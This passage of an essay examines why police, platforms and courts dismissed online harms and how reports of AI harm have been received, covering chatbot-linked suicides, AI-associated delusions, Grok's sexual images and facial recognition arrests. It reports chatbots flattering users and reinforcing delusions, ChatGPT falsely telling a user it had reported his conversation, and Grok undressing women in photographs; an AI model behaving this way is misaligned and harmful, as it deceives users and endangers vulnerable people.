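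Li and colleagues used a newer twelve-item version of the questionnaire to categorize what their interviewees said about platforms, rather than having the interviewees fill it in. Nearly every item appeared in the interviews, most often difficulty in reporting and an inadequate response. Researchers who check interviews against a list of betrayals will tend to find some, but this method does separate the harm done by the platform from the harm done by the person who posted the picture.

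Institutional betrayal mainly describes an effect of dismissal. A woman could tick the same box, "responding inadequately", whether an officer turned her away because he despised her or because he couldn't use a computer. Smith and Freyd do suggest some causes, including prestige, strict membership rules and a habit of putting reputation before people's welfare. Concern for reputation is an incentive that applies to platforms and police forces as well as universities. Membership rules fit platforms and police forces badly, since living in a police force's area doesn't make someone a member of it.

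Dismissing complaints can also lead to further dismissals. Smith and Freyd cite research which found that women who went to an emergency room after a sexual assault sought less follow-up care when staff treated them badly. If victims of online abuse react the same way, each dismissal reduces the number of complaints, which makes the problem look smaller to the people who set the next year's budget.

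### Comparing the explanations with the cases

The experiment on X comes closest to isolating a cause. X removed pictures reported under copyright law but ignored the same pictures when they were reported as non-consensual nudity. The women were the same, so prejudice against the person reporting cannot explain the difference. X also had a form for reporting non-consensual nudity and was able to delete pictures, so neither a missing form nor a technical limitation explains it. Legal liability is therefore the most likely cause, though the two forms also differed in other ways.

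Citron's account of Twitter's early years, when she advised the company, fits this. In 2009 Twitter had one safety employee, who tried to get the executives to act on threats, harassment and intimate images. They refused, and said the company would deal only with spam, copyright violations and impersonation. The inclusion of copyright is notable because Section 230 does not give platforms immunity from intellectual property claims. Twitter changed its rules after a new chief executive took over and the harassment of women in the video game industry brought it bad press. Either event could have led to the change, but the company had already known about the abuse for years.

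Incentives explain much less about court decisions. The New York judge who heard Ian Barber's case condemned the conduct but had no offence that fitted it, while California prosecutors could use extortion law against a website operator who had demanded money. A judge who rejects a badly drafted law on free-speech grounds is also responding to a problem with the law. Better statutes would help in these cases more than persuading judges that the harm is real.

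Police behaviour is harder to explain, because each of the six causes has some support. Lack of skill is the obvious reason why the officer who had never been on the internet told the nine-year-old girl's parents to change their number. It is a weaker explanation for what happened to Brianna Wu, the founder of a video game company, who received more than 180 death threats after she criticized online attacks on other women in her industry in 2014, because her case went to the FBI, which has plenty of technical expertise. By her account, the FBI told her seven months into the affair that nobody had read anything she had sent. The FBI's heavily redacted report, which Citron describes, shows that investigators interviewed people who admitted threatening her, yet the FBI concluded that there were no leads worth pursuing.

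English officers in 2023 also left out steps that need no technical skill, such as taking a statement, which they would have known how to do for a burglary. More training might still have helped, because an officer who doesn't know how a case will proceed may not bother to start it.

Naming a harm in law can bring in more complaints well before police know how to handle them. The rise in recorded image offences after England and Wales made it a crime to share private sexual images suggests that the new law encouraged victims to come forward or officers to record what they said. Yet two years after the law changed, the police who answered a survey reliably recognized only the familiar case of a divorcing partner, and hardly any had been trained to investigate the offence. Similarly, most of the control rooms that inspectors visited still had no code for stalking long after it became a specific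 offence.

There is less evidence that officers thought victims were lying. Jefts, for example, had brought the emails with her. In the English case where a course of stalking was split across five separate records, the police recorded the man's counter-allegation as a crime with the victim as suspect. This looks like misplaced trust, but it is one case and may have been confusion. Officers seem more often to have discounted a victim's judgement of her own danger. One noted that a woman receiving explicit messages from a stranger was "a professional" who could look after herself. According to Citron, a New York officer told another woman that she should feel good about strangers' sexual interest in a nude photograph posted without her permission. He understood the facts but did not take the harm as seriously as he probably would have taken a car theft.

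Researchers could test for prejudice directly by sending police or platforms matched complaints from men and women. The X experiment could not make this comparison because all five of its invented victims were women. Men such as Kenneth Zeran and Matthew Herrick have also failed to get help, but two cases are too few to show whether prejudice explains the dismissals, and Herrick may have faced prejudice because he is gay.

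The belief that online injury is unreal explains too little of the history. Police told wives to put up with violence, and employers told women to put up with groping, long before online abuse existed. Either the officials who dismissed online abuse were repeating an older habit, or the same outcome has had different causes at different times. The older habit is probably part of the explanation, since the excuses are so alike, but the advice to turn off the computer was new, and many officers probably gave it sincerely.

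### Where the causes run together

Some evidence fits several explanations equally well. When English officers chose the wrong grade of stalking offence, they nearly always chose the less serious one. An officer might do this because he thinks messages are trivial, because he doubts the victim's fear, or because the lesser offence means less work, and the file would look the same in each case. Another officer closed a complaint on the grounds that pursuing it was not proportionate to the resources available. Staff may have been short, but someone still decided that other complaints should get the available staff, possibly because this one seemed trivial.

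When a technology company says it lacks the capacity to handle a problem, it may mean that it has not yet had a good enough reason to pay for that capacity. Meta's chief technology officer said that moderating virtual reality at any meaningful scale was "practically impossible". Yet Citron points out that the company hired 3,000 more moderators when people began using Facebook's live video service to broadcast rapes. The chief technology officer may have been partly right, because listening to live conversation is harder than reviewing a posted picture.

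The best-supported explanation for the platforms' behaviour is incentives, and for the courts' it is outdated categories. Police officers most likely dismissed the harm because they thought it was minor, lacked the time or training to discover that they were wrong, and had no routine for handling a series of small acts. The evidence does not show how much each of these factors contributed.

A remedy aimed at the wrong cause can waste years, so the table lists, for each cause, one remedy that would address it and one that sounds reasonable but would not.

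| Cause of dismissal | A remedy that would address it | A remedy that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a word for the harm | Publicize a name with several different examples, including cases in which someone complained and won | Free lawyers for people who have already complained |
| Officials discount the person reporting | Have a second person review closed complaints without seeing the victim's name or sex | A new criminal offence, which the same officials would apply |
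| Officials think online injury is unreal or avoidable | Show them what happened later in earlier cases, including those in which the victim logged off | Better software for tracing accounts |
| The categories fit older harms | A law covering the conduct, and forms that accept several categories and link related reports | Urging officials to show more sympathy |
| The institution gains by ignoring the harm | Penalties for inaction and published figures on how it handles reports | A stricter written policy with no penalty behind it |
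| Officials lack skill or staff | Training, specialist teams and enough people to read the reports | A shorter deadline with no extra staff |

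## How far past cases predict the treatment of AI harm

People remember cyberstalking and "revenge porn" as cases of neglect because the victims turned out to be right. Suppose that in the 1990s police forces turned away fifty new kinds of complaint about computers, and that five of them involved serious harm. The other forty-five would have been forgotten, because people don't hold inquiries into worries that came to nothing. A historian twenty years later would find only the five, and might conclude that officials are nearly always wrong to turn away a new complaint, when in this example they were wrong one time in ten.

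Histories of other hazards have the same bias. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, acknowledge that most cases in the European Environment Agency's reports on early warnings involve warnings that nobody acted on. They therefore looked for the opposite mistake, in which governments regulate a risk that is minor or doesn't exist. According to The Nature Institute, they investigated 88 alleged examples. An earlier paper on the same question, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), concludes, as its title indicates, that many supposed false alarms were not false. This gives some support for heeding warnings, but the work concerns health and environmental hazards, and it leaves out alarms that never led to regulation. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for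 online harms.

The bias affects estimates of how often complaints were right more than it affects the evidence on how institutions handled them. The English inspectors picked their stalking files at random, and the Michigan researchers could not know in advance how X would treat their invented pictures, so neither group chose cases because they were famous disasters. One rough sample of early complaints comes from Working to Halt Online Abuse, a volunteer group founded in 1997. The Village Voice reported that the group received about 100 requests for help a week and judged 95% of them legitimate. That figure rests on the volunteers' own judgment, and people who seek out a support group probably have worse trouble than most, so the share of legitimate complaints to the police may have been lower.

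### Cyberporn, stalker counts and violent games

On 26 June 1995, Senator Charles Grassley told the US Senate that 83.5% of the photographs on the internet were pornographic. His speech, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Cyberporn* (1995), supported a bill to protect children from such material. He stressed that the figure came from Carnegie Mellon University, not "some religious organization". But the *Time* magazine article he put into the record that day applied the figure only to Usenet newsgroups (early discussion boards) where people stored pictures.

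Marty Rimm, an undergraduate, wrote the study, and a law journal published it. According to R Street Institute's *The ‘cyberporn’ scare of 1995, and the early Web’s corrective power*, Mike Godwin, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, compared it to surveying adult bookshops in Times Square and applying the results to an ordinary bookshop chain. In *Finding Marty Rimm*, Elmer-DeWitt (2015), who wrote *Time*'s cover story, calls that story by far the worst of his career. He sensed a problem with the study as he wrote, but didn't say so because he was afraid of losing the cover.

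Senators were already trying to ban online pornography before Rimm's paper appeared, so he did not start the alarm. Congress passed the Communications Decency Act in 1996, and the Supreme Court struck down its indecency provisions the following year. Fear of the internet did much to get the Act passed, but the Act also included Section 230, which survived and provided the immunity that later defeated lawsuits by Kenneth Zeran and Matthew Herrick.

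Estimates of online stalking had an even weaker basis. CyberAngels, a victims' group, put the worldwide total at 63,000 stalkers and 474,000 victims. The U.S. Attorney General repeated both figures in a 1999 footnote but warned that they came from "unspecified sources". Her staff based their own estimate on the share of Americans who had been stalked offline in the past year. They reasoned that if even a fraction of that share applied to the 80 million adults online, there might be tens or even hundreds of thousands of recent victims.

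In *Cyberstalking Hype*, the journalist Lewis Koch (2000) attacked all these numbers, complaining that the Attorney General's report described only six actual cases and relied heavily on a telephone survey of college women. One of the survey's authors told him it contained only a "couple of questions" on cyberstalking. Koch also borrowed the sociologist Joel Best's argument that journalists, politicians, academics and activists all gain from the discovery of a new crime, which is true, but they would gain just as much if the crime were real.

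Koch was right about the numbers but less convincing about the problem. He played down stalking partly because he could find only three killings behind the wave of state stalking laws, a standard that leaves out women who were terrified but not killed. The Village Voice describes one such woman, the author Jayne Hitchcock. After she criticized a literary agency online in 1996, forged posts offered her for sex and gave her address and telephone number. The local police did not know what a newsgroup was, and ten fellow members of a writers' newsgroup traced the posts for her. Hitchcock was a real victim, even though she also once called the police about a suspicious parcel that turned out to contain incense, a late Christmas present. Similarly, a crime can be real even if a number given for it has no source.

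Research on video games went wrong in a different way. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, many people blamed violent games such as Doom. The Washington Examiner's *It's time to pull the plug on America's latest moral panic* (2026) compares that reaction with current fears about social media. In psychologists' experiments, students played a violent or a non-violent game and then predicted how a character in an unfinished story would react. Those who had played the violent game expected more hostility, but expecting hostility from a fictional character is very different from committing violence. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent games to children, partly because the studies did not show that the games made children aggressive.

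Rimm, CyberAngels and the game researchers all made claims about totals or averages, rather than asking for help with something that had happened to them. Their false alarms are therefore a good reason to distrust alarming statistics about AI, but a weaker reason to distrust someone who brings her own chat history to the police.

### Orben's cycle of panics

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Orben (2020) points out that many parents today would be delighted if their children put down their phones and listened to a radio play. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, she uses Preston's work to introduce a theory of why such fears keep returning.

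The cycle is named after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a boulder up a hill forever. It has four stages. People begin to worry when a technology takes up a growing share of children's time, and often blame it for another trend, such as juvenile crime. Politicians take up the cause, which brings them publicity, and ask scientists for an answer. The scientists have little theory from the previous technology to build on, so they start again with the crudest question, whether the new one harms children in general. By the time they have learned to ask which children are harmed and by which uses, a newer technology has arrived and the public has lost interest in the old one.

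Comic books went through this cycle in the 1950s. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed them for delinquency, and his work helped bring in restrictive laws. But teenage aggression remained a problem, and people later blamed it on other media.

Orben criticizes societies for investigating new technologies slowly and wastefully, and she expects some future ones to be seriously harmful. She also argues that by the time the evidence is complete, a technology may be too widespread to change, so governments should sometimes act early and correct themselves later. Citing her as a reason to ignore complaints about AI therefore misreads her.

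Other writers object to the way people use lists of past panics. The Frailest Thing's *How (Not) to Learn From the History of Technology* questions whether the earlier technologies turned out well, since mere survival is a low standard. If they did, the warnings may have helped. When a town repairs its dam after an engineer's warning, no one finds out whether the dam would have burst without the repair.

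The harm from social media is still disputed. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, argue that it is large enough to change whole populations, but they also ask the narrower question of whether the product is reasonably safe for children. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* treats these as separate questions, and cites a 2019 study of more than 350,000 teenagers in which digital technology explained only 0.4% of the variation in well-being. A product could be unsafe for some children and still have little effect on the average. Suppose an app lowers the well-being of one teenager in a thousand by five points on a ten-point scale and has no effect on the others. The average falls by 0.005 points, which few surveys could detect, yet a million users would include a thousand who were badly hurt. It is not settled whether the real harm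 follows this pattern, and Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, note that professional scientific bodies have reached different conclusions.

A London coroner found that Molly Russell, who was 14 when she died by suicide in 2017, had died from depression and "the negative effects of online content". *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) begins with this case because scientists were still debating whether online platforms cause harm at all. The coroner did not have to wait for them to agree, since he could examine what Molly had seen. Similarly, a police officer or a company's safety team usually has one person's messages to read, and can often decide what to do next without knowing the average effect on everyone else.

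### When fear and dismissal go together

American institutions acted quickly on some new online harms. The FBI began an undercover operation against online child abuse in 1995, and it had led to 232 convictions by the end of 1998. In 1998, a national tip line for child exploitation opened, and Congress made it a crime to use the internet to entice a child into sex. Histories of neglect rarely include quick responses like these, so they make institutions look more uniformly dismissive than they were.

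The police who told the nine-year-old girl's parents to change their telephone number failed to recognize a sexual predator on the internet, even though few dangers frightened Americans more in those years.

Fear and dismissal can go together because different people are responsible for each. A senator reacts to a type of crime he has read about, while a desk officer handles one person's often confusing story. Public alarm can also teach the officer what a typical case looks like, such as a stranger befriending a child in a chat room, so that he overlooks one that looks different. An officer who learns that a famous statistic was baseless may trust the next complainant less, though there is no direct evidence of how often this happens.

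### What is different about AI

The earlier cases should be a good guide when someone uses AI to hurt another person. Marta, whose name and photograph a stranger gave to a flirtatious chatbot, is in much the same position as the Los Angeles woman whose stalker impersonated her in chat rooms. The earlier cases are a poorer guide when the harm comes from a person's own conversations with a chatbot, because there may be no human offender. Police look for a suspect, and most serious crimes require intent, so they may correctly conclude that they have nobody to investigate. But the victim can sue the company without having to trace an anonymous offender, and the company may have the money to pay damages. This makes a lawsuit more attractive than it was for most victims of image abuse.

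Nobody had all forty of Helen's messages in front of him, but a chatbot company can usually read a whole conversation, unless the user has deleted it or runs the model on her own computer. The company also has reasons not to look, or not to tell anyone what it finds. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes documents that four Meta employees gave to Congress to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children. The employees said Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta said any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

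Even a complete record may not show what caused the harm. When a man posts his former girlfriend's nude photographs, the cause of her distress is fairly obvious. If someone becomes delusional during months of talking to a chatbot, the illness may have come first, and the replies may have worsened it, had no effect or delayed a crisis. Investigators may be unable to repeat the conversation because the company has changed the model. Matias told the University of Cambridge that technology products change daily or weekly and adapt to each user, so even a company's own staff may not fully understand them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that companies in many industries pay for research that shifts attention from the product to the user's behaviour. That behaviour does sometimes explain the harm, so a careful investigator has to consider it without assuming it was the cause.

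AI also gets far more political attention than email did in 1995, and some of the loudest warnings come from the people who build AI. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) calls this an "inverted" panic and argues that talk of catastrophe works as marketing, since it implies that the product is immensely powerful. That may explain why executives talk this way, but it doesn't show whether they are right. The attention may not help someone like Marta, because a legislature can spend a year debating superintelligence without asking who handles complaints about impersonation.

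An officer who uses a chatbot every day will understand her complaint better than the 1990s officer who had never been on the internet, but he may find it harder to believe that such an ordinary tool did any damage. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* found that personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young.

### Six predictions

The earlier cases suggest six predictions about how institutions will treat reports of harm from AI. Anyone making these predictions in December 2026 already knows some of the AI cases, so a correct prediction is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2022. News reports are also a biased test of them, because journalists mostly hear about complaints that ended badly.

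| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Institutions give non-physical harm low priority until someone dies | They change a product or open an inquiry because of distress, dependence or humiliation alone |
| Reports succeed first under an older category, such as fraud or copyright | Reports under a new AI category get results just as early and as often |
| Staff tell the person complaining to stop using the product | Staff usually save the conversation and check the product for a fault |
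| Public recognition of a harm follows organized campaigns and lawsuits | A company or regulator announces the harm first, because of ordinary complaints or its own monitoring |
| Rules change years before front-line practice does | An independent check finds staff following a new rule within about a year |
| Officials take a low number of reports to mean little harm | Officials who quote a low number also investigate how many people were exposed and how many would have reported |

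The expectation that institutions will respond more readily to deaths than to distress comes mainly from stalking cases, in which police told victims to come back if the stalker confronted them. Image abuse is a partial exception, since Holly Jacobs and other campaigners won new laws largely by describing humiliation and damage to their working lives. Besides indifference, the pattern exists partly because a death can bring in a coroner, who must find out what happened and can demand records, while a living person who is only distressed has to persuade someone to investigate.

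Treating a new harm as an older kind of wrong is probably the most reliable way to get institutions to act. Copyright law worked on X, extortion law worked in California, and the FBI moved fastest against a crime that was already widely hated. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* argues that blackmail with a deepfake, a realistic AI-made fake, raises no new ethical puzzle because the wrong is deliberate deception to coerce someone. That is a good reason for the police to charge the blackmailer under existing law, but if they record only "blackmail", people counting AI harms won't find the case.

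Advice to stop using the product will sometimes be sensible, for instance when a chatbot insults the man using it. It doesn't help Marta, who never used the bot that impersonates her, and it does little for someone who is dependent on a chatbot and can't easily stop. Evidence that staff give everyone this advice without asking about their situation would support the prediction.

Lawsuits over AI may come sooner than they did for image abuse, because there is a known company to sue and a written record of the conversation. Recognition of the harm may then come sooner too. Recognition here means a public admission or a visible change in practice, because a company may know about a harm privately for years, and outsiders would learn of it only through a leak.

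English police practice on stalking was still behind the law after more than a decade. AI companies can move faster in one respect, because a change to a model reaches every user at once, whereas a police force has to train each officer. The people who read complaints still have to be trained individually, so a similar delay is more likely at police forces and support desks than in the models.

Low counts are the hardest to judge because they are sometimes accurate. Orben and Matias want public registries where people can report harm from technology, and Matias told the University of Cambridge that it doesn't help to tell people to distrust their own experience for lack of evidence when nobody is collecting it. A registry would still miss people who don't know it exists or don't connect their trouble with AI. Chatbot companies could estimate what it misses by checking a random sample of conversations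 for signs of harm, which police in 1999 could not do. If a company took a large enough sample, let outsiders check the work and still found very little, there would be good reason to believe its low count.

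## How reports of harm from AI have been received

### Chatbots and self-harm

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after ten months of talking to bots on Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. His parents had noticed him withdrawing but did not know he had become attached to a chatbot, so apparently nobody complained to the company while he was alive. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. On the day she filed, the company announced new protections for minors, including a message directing users who mentioned self-harm to a helpline.

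In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the company argued that the First Amendment protected the bot's replies as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to accept this argument at such an early stage and let most of the claims go ahead. The company had not asked her to apply Section 230, the immunity that ended Matthew Herrick's case against Grindr, perhaps because its own model had written the replies. In October 2025 the company announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its bots, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Talk 650 KSTE's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) describes the settlement as mediated.

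Nearly two years passed between the death and the settlement, and no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Being able to sue the company helps other families less if it runs out of money before their cases end.

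Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that nobody intervened. In Helen's case, each officer who dealt with her forty messages had looked at only one. If the Raines are right, OpenAI had a record of the whole series but no routine for getting it to a person who could act.

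On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls a month later. In court it denied responsibility, saying that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times. Both sides' figures may be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still make a suicidal boy worse in between. The recommendations help OpenAI's case on causation, but they also suggest that its software repeatedly detected the danger. Sending every such conversation to a human reader would also have a drawback, because some people confide in a chatbot because they expect nobody else to read what they write.

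State officials first responded with letters. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would have to answer for harm to children. In September, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal powers over OpenAI's planned restructuring, wrote to the company about the reported deaths. In December, more than forty attorneys general asked companies to curb "sycophantic and delusional" replies. A sycophantic chatbot flatters its users or agrees with whatever they say.

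Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, about fourteen months after the first letter. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The states allege that ChatGPT assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also mention poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking, but most of their examples are physical harms or could lead to them.

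Consumer law is attractive to states because suing over misleading claims generally does not require proof that a chatbot caused any particular death. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the same approach had won $942 million from Meta. Seven of the eight attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans, so party politics may have played some part. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one set of allegations than to eight separate investigations.

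OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding to them, but that no system could be perfect. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards, in August 2026, a year after the Raines sued and two months before the eight states did.

### The dispute over delusions

Allan Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto with no history of mental illness, tried to report his own case. In May 2025 he spent three weeks discussing mathematics with ChatGPT, which told him he had made a world-changing discovery. When he realized the discovery was worthless, he told the chatbot to report the conversation to OpenAI. It said it had, although it had no way to do so. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support desk and received several automated messages before he reached a person, according to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied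 the transcript. Brooks sued the company that November.

OpenAI had reacted much faster to a different complaint a few weeks earlier. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people excessively. Users mocked it online, and the company began to withdraw it three days after its release. In May it acknowledged that such flattery could affect mental health and encourage emotional dependence. Thousands of people could see the fault by typing a question, whereas seeing what had gone wrong in Brooks's conversation meant reading it at length.

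Psychiatrists disagree about whether chatbots cause delusions, worsen them or merely feature in them. People with psychosis had delusions about radio, television and the internet before chatbots existed, so a patient whose delusions involve ChatGPT might have fallen ill anyway. But unlike a radio, a chatbot can reply, agree with a false belief and supply new arguments for it at any hour.

In 2025, Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, published a detailed case report on a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot told her she was not crazy. She had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant. She recovered with treatment, but the delusions returned three months later, when she was using the chatbot again and sleeping badly. Because she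 was both short of sleep and using the chatbot each time, the case cannot show which mattered more.

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who had warned of the risk in 2023, has better evidence of how often doctors notice the problem. He and two colleagues searched the clinical notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. In results published in 2026, they identified 38 patients, about seven in 10,000, whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health, often by reinforcing delusions. The true figure is probably higher, because doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots. However, the notes cannot show that any of these patients would have stayed well without one. Other patients seemed to benefit, for instance by using a chatbot for company.

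Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London examined cases reported in the press. They found delusions but little sign of the hallucinations and disordered thinking that often accompany them in schizophrenia, and they prefer the term "AI-associated delusions" to the popular "AI psychosis". Press reports are weak evidence about the illness itself, since a journalist who never saw the medical notes may have left out the other symptoms.

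The research best supports the view that chatbots can worsen delusions in people who are already ill or vulnerable. Chatbots may sometimes cause a first episode too, but researchers would have to follow healthy people from before they started using one to show that, and none of these three groups did. Meanwhile, staff who receive a report like Brooks's can read the conversation to see whether the chatbot is encouraging the belief, whatever first caused it.

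### Sexual images made with Grok

Around the end of December 2025, people on X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by X's parent company xAI, to undress women in photographs. Grok posted the results on the site. The research group AI Forensics studied images from the week to 1 January and found that 53% contained people in "minimal attire", as Computer Weekly reported. Of those, 81% showed people who appeared to be women.

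*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse were made and shared on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that figure from a sample, counting sexualized images that appeared to show children. "At least" is therefore too strong, and some of the images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material, but even a tenth of that number would be a serious failure.

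The writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with X's owner, Elon Musk, reported images of herself to X, including one based on a photograph taken when she was 14. According to her later lawsuit, X first replied that the images did not break its rules. Instagram had given much the same answer to a woman in the Michigan interviews.

X publicly put the responsibility on its users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes a statement from X's safety account that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. X also said that it removed illegal material and suspended accounts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026). A man who asks a chatbot to undress his colleague deserves the blame for asking, but suspending him would stop only him, while changing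 Grok could also stop others who make the same request.

Regulators acted quickly. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on Monday 5 January and demanded an explanation by Friday. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the weekend, and on the following Monday Ofcom opened a formal investigation (Ofcom, 2026). By 15 January, about three weeks after the images began to spread, X had announced measures to stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. In the 2024 Michigan experiment, X had removed none of the 25 pictures reported as non-consensual nudity after the same length of time.

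The speed of the response probably had more to do with visible harm and an existing law than with anyone's understanding of AI. Anyone, including ministers and reporters, could see the pictures, and some showed children. Britain already had a law that required X to protect people from illegal intimate images, with fines of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Regulators in 1999 had no comparable power over a website that published a stalker's advertisements.

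X's changes did not end the problem. Taylor Wessing (2026) noted that on the morning of 15 January, users in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make pictures of real people in swimwear. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that *Wired* found dozens of non-consensual sexual fakes on Grok's own website in June. The subjects included celebrities and an American politician, and people were openly sharing instructions for bypassing the restrictions. Clubic also reports that SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in filings made before its public share sale.

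Formal decisions took much longer than the first response. Early in 2026, Ofcom confirmed in reply to a *Freedom of Information request* that it had issued no notice of breach to X or xAI. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that in October, nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law. The decision will also cover how X receives and handles complaints. Part of the delay comes from the law, which requires Ofcom to send the company any provisional finding of a breach and consider its reply before making a final one.

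The European Union's ban on AI tools for making fake nudes took effect in the first week of December 2026, almost a year after the images appeared. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had, since the Digital Services Act already required large platforms to assess and reduce such risks. The British case somewhat supports her doubt, because X changed Grok under an existing law, within days of Ofcom's first letter.

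### Wrongful arrests after face matches

Facial recognition software compares a face in a picture with those in a database and returns the most similar ones. When a wrong match leads police to arrest an innocent man, he has to complain to the same police. Detectives have some reason to doubt him, because guilty people also say they are innocent.

In February 2025 a delivery man exposed himself to a woman in a Manhattan building. She described him as about 5 feet 6 inches tall and about 160 pounds. Software picked out Trevis Williams, who is 6 feet 2 and weighed 230 pounds, and the woman then chose his photograph from a set of six. In April the police arrested Williams and showed him the surveillance pictures, which he swore were of somebody else. "Of course you're going to say that wasn't you," the detective answered, according to The New York Times (2025).

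The detective asked what would happen if he pulled Williams's employment records, and Williams told him to do it. The police charged him the next day. The culprit appeared to work for Amazon, but the police never asked the company who had been delivering to the building. Williams's phone location data put him about 12 miles away at the time of the crime, yet he spent more than two days in jail, and the case lasted until July.

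The New York police say the woman's identification, not the software, justified the charge. That may satisfy the law, but the identification was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the culprit. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), count at least seven people whom police wrongly arrested after showing witnesses a line-up that included a match from facial recognition software.

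US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, on 14 July 2025 for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Fargo police first interviewed her on 19 December, more than five months later, the Tampa Free Press reported. By then her lawyer had obtained bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* reports that prosecutors told the Fargo detective about the records on 12 December and that she left custody on Christmas Eve. She spent 163 days in custody, all but twelve of them before the detective heard about the records.

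The match may not explain the whole delay. Fargo police said they could not tell whether Lipps had spent part of that time serving a sentence for a probation violation or fighting extradition. Her lawyers say they have seen an email, sent the day she was arrested, notifying North Dakota officials of the arrest.

In March 2026 Fargo police said they had used the right safeguards. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that a week later their chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted mistakes. A neighbouring force had run facial recognition on a fake identity card, and Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed it had also done so on the surveillance pictures of the woman. Zibolski banned the use of other departments' face searches and ordered training. He did not apologize to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. She has since sued the city and a detective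 for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

In another case, most of the officers may not have known they were relying on software. Yu and Wessler describe how a bank's investigator told officers in one Maryland county that facial recognition had identified Kimberlee Williams as a fraudster. The investigator told officers in two other counties only that someone had recognized her, and that she was a suspect in the first county's case. Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. She spent six months in jail in 2021, although her social media posts would have shown where she was.

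Judges who issue warrants may not be given all the facts either. Robert Dillon told Florida police that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home, and a search of licence-plate cameras found no sign of his car near the scene. The police left both facts out when they asked for a warrant, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The ACLU represents him, and no court has yet tested its account.

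In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit over such an arrest, and wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Alain Vizcay Osorio had sued a detective who allegedly relied on a face match alone to arrest him for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Vizcay Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case has not reached trial.

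By June 2026 the ACLU knew of 15 such arrests in the United States. That is a small number compared with the thousands of searches that New York police alone run each year, some of which have produced matches in rape and murder cases. But the count includes only arrests that became public, and a defendant who pleads guilty to get out of jail might never be counted.

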